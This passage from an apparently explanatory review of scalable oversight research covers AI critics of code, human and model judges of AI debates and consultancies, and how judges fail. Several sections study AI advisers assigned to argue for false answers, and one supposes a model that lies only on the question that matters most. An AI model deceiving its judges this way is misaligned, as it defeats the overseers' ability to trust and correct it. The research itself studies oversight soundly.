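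The experiments don't show which setting is best. McAleese and colleagues say that finding out would require collecting data and training separately for each setting, which was too expensive. The best setting also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Checking twenty false alarms may be worthwhile to catch one security hole, but not to catch a spelling mistake in a comment.

Some contractors began with CriticGPT's critique already in the form and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their reviews were much more complete than those of unaided contractors and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the unaided ones. For a given level of completeness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than the model alone did at any setting.

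OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports as its headline result that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, meaning that another contractor preferred the assisted review in about 60% of comparisons. The figure doesn't measure how often assisted people were right, or how much more often they were right than unassisted people.

A smaller experiment with professional developers was less encouraging. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of short programs with inserted problems. Some started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and others from a review that listed every inserted problem. The researchers wrote these complete reviews but presented them as AI-generated.

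The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and they mostly looked at the places the AI had pointed to. Even the complete list saved them no time, because they still had to check each item against the code.

This result doesn't contradict the CriticGPT study, because GPT-4 had no special training as a critic here and most of the inserted problems were things like duplicated code or misleading documentation. But both studies suggest that people are better at removing a critic's false alarms than at finding the problems it misses. Developers who look mainly at the code the critic flags are unlikely to find a bug elsewhere.

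### Agreement about critiques

McAleese and colleagues also checked how much contractors agreed when they rated the same critiques. The contractors agreed much more on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and they could read a description of it. For example, one contractor may prefer a critique that finds a serious bug but makes one false claim, while another prefers a critique with two small but accurate points. Once both know what the bug is, they have a shared reason to choose the critique that found it.

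Saunders and colleagues had found a similar problem with summaries. Contractors agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, and about as often on which of two summaries was better. Random choices would have produced 50% agreement. These rates are no evidence that critiques were easier to judge than the summaries themselves, though that is why critics are supposed to help.

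Disagreement of this kind probably also makes critics worse. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code, the critics did much worse in automated tests where GPT-4 replaced the contractors. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a bad reward model. Inserting bugs solves this problem during training because raters can compare a critique with a description of the bug, but they have no such description when a critic reviews new work.

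### Whether verdicts improve

Finding more flaws is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, which they had trained only on code, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data wasn't code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

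CriticGPT found hundreds of errors outside code. But its 24% isn't directly comparable to the 6% from a second reading, because the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged all of them, it revealed four times as many problems as a second reading did. If it flagged a quarter of them, it revealed problems in 24% of that quarter, or 6% of all the answers, which is the same as a second reading, though it would still have saved people from rereading the other three-quarters. The contractors had also just read a criticism of each answer, which may have made some of them too harsh, and there was no answer key to check their judgments against.

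Programming contest problems come with tests that serve as an answer key. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which and couldn't run the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy.

The team suspects the comparison was unfair to the critic. They had sampled many solutions to get each pair, while the critic, an early version without the search procedure, had one attempt at each solution. Even so, this experiment measured most directly whether people reached the right verdict, and it found no clear benefit.

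Saunders and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to choose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made a single person's choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that good enough critiques can improve people's choices, and that the model's critiques in 2022 either did not help or helped too little for an experiment of that size to detect.

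### Newer models on short programs

Both OpenAI studies used models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so their error rates are weak evidence of what critics can do now. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models, working alone with no human judge, on short Python and Java programs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. When they rejected a buggy program and explained why, the explanation identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time, according to other models that compared the explanation with the correct code.

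Detecting bugs inserted into short programs is therefore nearly solved, and false alarms are now the larger problem. The models rejected 10.6% of the supposedly correct programs when Farrag asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix.

Many of those rejections turned out to be right. Farrag had already checked the programs against the strongest public tests, but further checks found defects in 79 of the 424 that had passed. Some failed only at extreme values, such as numbers too large for the program to store. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

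Any experiment with inserted errors assumes that the program was correct before someone added the bug. If the program already had another bug, the experiment counts a critic's finding it as a false alarm. As critics improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be real bugs that the answer key omits.

When most code is correct, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of a model's flags wrong. At Farrag's corrected rates, if 10 out of 100 programs are buggy, a model that explains its verdicts will flag nearly all 10 and about five correct ones. If only one program is buggy, it will flag that one and about six correct ones.

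### Errors spread over a long work

Inserted bugs can be used to measure how often a critic finds a particular kind of error, but not how common that error is in real work, because the experimenter decides how many to insert. Training on inserted bugs can also skew what a critic looks for. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, even though ChatGPT made them in practice.

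The inserted bugs were also local. The tampered answers averaged just under 400 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and a contractor could usually point to the line that was wrong. By contrast, one function in a large program might return a distance in metres while another, several files away, treats it as feet. Each function looks correct on its own, so a critic that comments on quoted lines has no obvious line to attach the objection to. A long report can have the same kind of flaw if its conclusion is slightly stronger than each chapter supports.

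McAleese and colleagues didn't test errors of this kind, and their critic couldn't explore a project with more than one file. A later code reviewer at OpenAI can search a whole repository and run the code, but errors of this kind are still hard to test for. A contractor can insert a wrong line in minutes, but creating a convincing flaw in the design of a large program may require rewriting much of it, and people would then have to agree that it was a flaw.

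## Experiments in which people judge answers they cannot check alone

The contractors who reviewed code and summaries could have found many of the flaws themselves with enough time. In another group of experiments, the judge lacks something essential, such as years of legal training or the text that a question is about. The researchers have an answer key, but the judge does not see it.

### Arguing about a story the judge has not read

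Much of this work uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. One story is about passengers trapped on an alien ship, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. In both answers, the ship wants to deliver the passengers unharmed, either to its masters or to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but one writer argued that masters who want undamaged captives are probably bounty hunters, and a judge who hasn't read the story might believe this.

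In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers as debaters. Each writer read the stories and defended assigned answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of $0.50 if it was wrong and $0.10 if it was right, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

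The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised their accuracy to 72–74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%.

The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the mistakes in them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added written rebuttals and gave 16 of the best judges up to five minutes for each judgement. These judges were right 75% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference is small enough to be chance, and there is no sign that the rebuttals helped.

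Michael and colleagues kept the story from the judge and got a different result. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges, and software verified the debaters' quotations. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story.

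In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, language models made the arguments. One model wrote 16 versions of each turn, and another picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. People who can read the whole text score about 89% on such questions, so debate closed most of the gap between them and people who can't. Model judges were less accurate than human judges, but they also did better with debate than with consultancy.

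| Experiment | What the judge could read | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | 72–74% | – | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for up to 5 minutes, quotations | 75% | – | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations only | – | 80% | 78% |
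| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, AI debaters | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

### Why quotations matter

A judge who hasn't read an invented story can't test a bare claim about it, because general knowledge doesn't help. The judge can rely only on certified quotations from the story.

But no quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters. If a lone consultant makes this claim, the judge has to trust them. In a debate, the opponent would quote any mention of bounty hunters, so the lack of such a quotation is evidence that the claim is true. Michael and colleagues think this explains why their debaters quoted less per round than the consultants but still left judges better informed.

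A judge who has the story can search it for the word "bounty". The arguments may still save time or explain a difficult passage, but the judge can now find out everything the debaters know. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Human-AI Complementarity*, based on the experiments by Parrish and by Michael, that debate helps only when the debaters know more than the judge.

Access to the story may not be the whole explanation, though. Parrish's writers couldn't respond to judges' questions, and judges in the first experiment typically spent less than a minute on each judgment. Michael's judges could question the debaters and ask for more rounds. None of these four experiments varied only the judge's access to the story.

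The use of AI debaters also complicates the results in the table. Michael and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4 as well, and debate did no better than consultancy. In the GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. The AI consultancies may therefore have gone well because GPT-4 was bad at deception, a weakness that stronger models may not share.

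Michael and colleagues examined the judges' wrong verdicts. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides. They therefore expect more skilled speakers to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat, and they say this needs further tests. Their judges began with no strong opinion about the answer, unlike the judges in later debates about COVID-19 claims.

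### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler setup than debate, in which people answered questions while talking with a chatbot. These people scored at least 9 percentage points higher than either people or the chatbot alone. On four-option exam questions from many subjects, people were right 57% of the time alone and 75% with the chatbot, while the chatbot alone scored 66% with the best prompting method. On the stories, where people had five minutes per question, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the chatbot, and the chatbot alone scored 67%.

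Participants described sensible methods. They asked the chatbot for individual facts before asking for an answer, put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

The experiment was small, with 100 questions in each condition and four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did much better alone than the others and beat the chatbot. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked, but this feedback isn't available when nobody knows the answer.

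*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reanalyses the transcripts and offers a less favourable explanation for the exam results. People who ended up right had sent the chatbot fewer messages on average than people who ended up wrong (4.5 against 5.6), and people did best on questions where they sent none. This suggests that participants answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

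Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right by luck. Alone, they score 55. A chatbot scores 65 and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the chatbot on the rest, the team scores 40 + 39, or 79. That is 14 points more than the chatbot scores alone, even though the person hasn't examined any of its arguments.

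Now suppose a newer chatbot also gets those 40 questions right, with no change on the other 60. The team still scores 79, but the chatbot now scores 79 alone, so the person adds nothing. Oversight of a model that knows more than its judge would have to work on the 60 questions the person can't answer, and under this strategy the person doesn't check the chatbot's answers to those questions.

The transcripts don't prove that people followed this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even if every conversation helped. The strategy also can't explain the result on the stories, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. In that task, the chatbot could find passages in a text that people had no time to read, and people could check the quotations.

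### Two experiments with unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that people would know little about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with a chatbot. Each person's questions were chosen so that the chatbot, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation, much like a one-turn debate.

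Working alone, participants were right about 55% of the time. With the chatbot they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had also read the two arguments. They would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's direct answer every time. Only the 69% is clearly below that, and the difference between the two chatbot groups could be due to chance.

In the quarter of cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. A benefit limited to these cases has little effect on overall accuracy. For example, a 16-point gain on that quarter would raise overall accuracy by only four points, and a loss of about five points on the other three-quarters would cancel it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the finding is tentative and needs further study.

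Some people caught the chatbot's errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant was right although the chatbot's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Both methods rely on the chatbot being inconsistent, so they would probably work less well with a model that kept to a wrong answer without contradicting itself.

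The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time"; in fact, 75% were correct.

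Half of them also received six AI-written suggestions for what to research. One question, for example, asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. The highest-priority suggestions were to look up both words. That was sound advice, but experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

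The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to conclude much about how useful GPT-4's answers were, but hours of access to them produced no obvious advantage over a search engine.

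### Research that increases confidence in a wrong answer

Participants in the second experiment became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, both with and without the suggestions. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

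This reasoning is partly sound, since a search that finds no problem is evidence for an answer. But it can't justify a rise in average confidence across wrong answers. Suppose each wrong answer contains one false claim among ten, and a person who starts out 75% sure that an answer is right checks three of its claims at random. When the answer is wrong, they miss the false claim 70% of the time, and should then be about 81% sure. The other 30% of the time they find it, and their confidence should drop to zero. Their average confidence across wrong answers should therefore fall to about 57%.

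Participants became more confident in wrong answers after researching them, probably because they gave too much weight to each detail they could confirm or failed to recognise contradictions. Only 12 questions had wrong answers, and a web search may have been unusually misleading on some of those. Participants' confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so their research was of some use.

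Feedback can help people learn which AI assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about physics, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Some assistants were always right in the early conversations and others were always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, people followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

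Bowman's team, Michael's team and Parrish's first team all showed judges the right answer after each question. Michael's team did so to see how well debate works once judges have learned to use it. But this feedback may make the results too optimistic for questions whose answers come years later or never.

### What debate should have to beat

Debate's ten-point leads over consultancy are leads over advisers who could not choose their answers.

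In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, but a language model with the full text answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly. A person who accepted that model's answer without reading any arguments would have done better than the debate judges.

This is why Recchia and colleagues want researchers to compare new methods with open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Their own two methods did not beat it either.

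Recchia and colleagues used a fairly mild version. Roger, who coined the term in 2024, used it for an adviser that developers train on judges' verdicts to be as convincing as possible, whether or not it is right. Recchia and colleagues agree that such an adviser would be harder to beat.

Ordinary consultancy is still useful as a worst-case test. A model could be honest on 99 questions out of 100 and lie on the one that matters most, and a judge who always agreed with it would score 99% but miss the lie. Because half the advice in ordinary consultancy is wrong, it shows much more clearly whether judges can resist a dishonest expert, and it gives researchers plenty of wrong advice to study. Debate's ten-point lead is good evidence that it helps judges resist such an expert, but not that people with debate would do better than people who trust an honest model.

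Open consultancy also looks better when the model is bad at arguing for false answers, as GPT-4 was in 2023. The conversations in Jones's study used a later model, GPT-4.5. In the last conversation of the first experiment, about a question each person was unsure of, GPT-4.5 persuaded people 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the truth was easier to defend. The study didn't test debate, since people heard no opponent who could expose the falsehoods.

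### Dividing the cases between people and AI

A person working with an AI can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Recchia's participants went from 55% to 69% with help from a chatbot that scored 75% by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for this pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments. MIT Sloan, the business school where the three researchers work, reports that the teams did significantly worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

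Results varied widely around the average. Teams tended to lose when they had to make a decision and gain when they had to create something. If people were better than the AI at a task, the team usually beat both, but if the AI was better, the team usually did worse than the AI. These findings are discouraging for oversight, because checking an AI's answer is a decision and AI is better than people at a growing number of tasks. But the studies were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall loss was no longer detectable in those from 2022 and 2023.

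One way around the problem is to give people only the cases they still judge better than AI does. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. People and an AI system judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and careful human ratings served as the answer key. The AI system, which searched the web, was right 87.7% of the time. People, also using web search, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

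The AI system rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of ratings that agreed. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the ratings agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority judgment of people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the verdict was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The only help that worked was showing the AI's search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict. This raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% and did no harm when the AI was wrong.

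They also tried a simple debate, showing raters the AI's full arguments for and against a sentence's accuracy side by side. This neither helped nor misled the raters, and the researchers suspect that the raters ignored it. As in Parrish's experiments, the raters could consult the sources, and quotations helped them more than arguments did.

When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with this evidence and again took majority votes, total accuracy rose to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, since earlier raters could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate, so help that benefits beginners may hinder more experienced raters.

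Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%, because they saw only the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. The AI was more confident about the other 1,638, which no person checked, and it got about 125 of them wrong.

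## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to models, which let them change the task, the judge or the format while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can also score every verdict automatically when the questions have an answer key.

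A weak model is a poor substitute for a person, though. It may have learned the relevant facts in training, and it doesn't get bored while reading a transcript. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is also unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions directly. They say it is uncertain whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments. Model judges are therefore more useful for comparing formats, and for finding out why one fails, than for predicting how well people would judge.

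### Nine tasks with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues turned nine sets of questions into choices between two answers. For three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, as in the hidden-story experiments with people. Five sets covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The last set included images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, did all the arguing in the main experiment. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

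Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. When the article was hidden, debate also made every judge except Gemma more accurate than answering alone, but all four did better when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than without it. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its own result as a judge is weak evidence about oversight of a stronger model.

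They also compared open consultancy with open debate, which adds an opponent. In open consultancy, judges accepted the adviser's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

Suppose an adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions, as Gemini was when nothing was hidden, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The judge gives about 77 correct verdicts and accepts about 14 wrong answers. Now suppose an opponent's arguments lead the judge to accept only 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge then gives about 75 correct verdicts but accepts only 8 wrong answers. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, the second judge may be better despite being slightly less accurate.

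### Stronger models on code and puzzles

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks in which nothing is hidden, using much stronger models. They used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer is right only if every cell matches.

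The same model plays both proposer and critic. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic decides whether it agrees. They then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same solution but no critic.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
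| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Debate improved the verdicts of three judges by 14 to 16 points and made no detectable difference to the other two. For those two, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about three to five points, so it may have missed smaller ones.

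Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Adding a critic reduced wrong acceptances from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts with the Gemini models, from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pair. Gemini's solutions were wrong on 37.5% of the puzzles, so its judge accepted about half of the wrong ones without a critic and less than a quarter with one. Judges rarely rejected right solutions, with or without a critic. Giving judges more to read didn't have the same effect. On the code problems, a second independent consultant made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pair's judge and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

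Part of the larger Qwen pair's gain came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test of its own, which sometimes led it to invent bugs. For example, one program changed a list entry only after checking that it existed. The judge overlooked the check, described damage that could never occur and overruled two debaters who had correctly said the program worked.

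With a simpler prompt, the same judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. This reduced debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more robust estimate for this pair. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so the gains from debate there may be inflated too.

The gain from debate shrank again when the team replaced the Qwen judge with the 122B model that had written the solutions. It was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 points with the simpler one, and the 1.9-point gain could be chance. As in Kenton's experiment, debate helped little when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

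Rebuttals did not improve the judging. On the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who read the whole debate, and their verdicts matched 94–99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, the version without rebuttals cost about two cents per problem, compared with about six for the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

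This differs greatly from the theory, in which a chain of replies narrows a large dispute to something the judge can check. In a programming contest, the critic can often name one input on which the program fails, and the judge can check it immediately. Longer exchanges may matter more when no single example settles the question, or when models train on the results, which this experiment didn't test.

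### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three successful pairs from the other two. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that alone does not explain the difference. Debaters that solved 60–74% of the problems correctly classified 76–91% of the solutions.

A better predictor was whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones more accurately than the judge could alone. The critic was more accurate in the three successful pairs, and the judge's macro-F1 rose to within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairs, the critic was at best slightly more accurate than the judge, so even a judge that always followed it would have gained almost nothing.

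The judge also had to check the critic's objection instead of treating it as one more opinion. An AI reviewer read transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The three judges that benefited did so in at least 91% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Adding a critic seems to have made these two judges check less.

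One contest problem provides an example of a useful objection. A program must arrange a given number of nodes in a tree so that the sizes of its branches add up to a requested total. Each node heads a branch made up of itself and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, with two nodes directly under the top one. The proposer's program failed to reject the impossible totals of 3 and 4 because it rejected only totals smaller than the number of nodes.

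Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. With a critic present, the critic pointed out that the smallest total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. The judge derived this for itself and worked out that, given three nodes and a requested total of 3, the program would build a tree with a total of 5. Neither debater had tried that input. The judge rejected the program, which had in fact failed six of the problem's ten tests.

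The gpt-oss judge failed a much easier check. A program was supposed to count how many points must be blocked for a given number *n*. It set *m* to 1, doubled *m* until it was at least as large as *n*, and printed 4*m*. When *n* is 0, *m* stays at 1 and the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The critic raised this case in its last speech, although it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge responded with a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for *n* = 0 that the code doesn't contain. It accepted the program with 99% confidence.

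Five pairs are too few to establish a general law. They also can't show which condition matters more, because the three successful pairs met both conditions and the other two met neither. No one compared the AI reviewer's labels with a person's. Still, developers can use a sample of problems with known answers to measure both conditions before they rely on a critic.

A judge that ends up about as accurate as the critic is useful mainly as a safeguard against a dishonest critic. This experiment didn't test that safeguard, because the critics could take whichever side they believed. They mostly erred by failing to object. On the puzzles, they objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2% of cases, so a judge that trusted an objection was rarely misled.

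Faulty answer keys can also distort such experiments. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the rate at which judges accepted wrong programs from 30%, when they saw only the proposer's answer, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task was to produce a daily series that included both the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly returned ten days. The judge accepted them, but the test was written to pass only programs that returned nine. A later review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

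### People and models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared people and models directly in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

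| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points, while accuracy among those who questioned a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultancy group had started ten points higher, so the two groups finished only about nine points apart. People were still unreliable after a debate, since guessing would have scored 50%. Their confidence was some guide to whether they were right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% were right after reading it. Among the 28% who rated their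 confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right.

Most of the models began above 84%, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had little room to improve, while people had started below chance. The results therefore don't simply show that people learn from debate and models don't. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not too weak to evaluate their arguments. That would fit both Gemma's collapse and Kenton's results, but Carro and colleagues didn't directly vary the gap in strength between judge and debaters.

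The researchers also instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about each subject, to make their position more like that of the people. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across both beliefs rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps a false belief may only be following the instruction. In an earlier experiment on contested claims, model judges with detailed personas did better than people.

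Panels of judges also had mixed results. When the researchers combined people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate didn't raise accuracy further. Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven didn't improve their final accuracy either.

Discussion among models could spread mistakes. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 8.6% of the time. When the seven judges came from a mix of models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using different models. A panel of identical models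 is still a doubtful safeguard, since its members are likely to miss the same errors.

### Advisers who may change their minds

Debaters have to keep defending their answers even after hearing a good objection. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested an alternative. Two advisers who disagree look for the crux of their disagreement, such as one disputed premise. After each exchange, an adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides.

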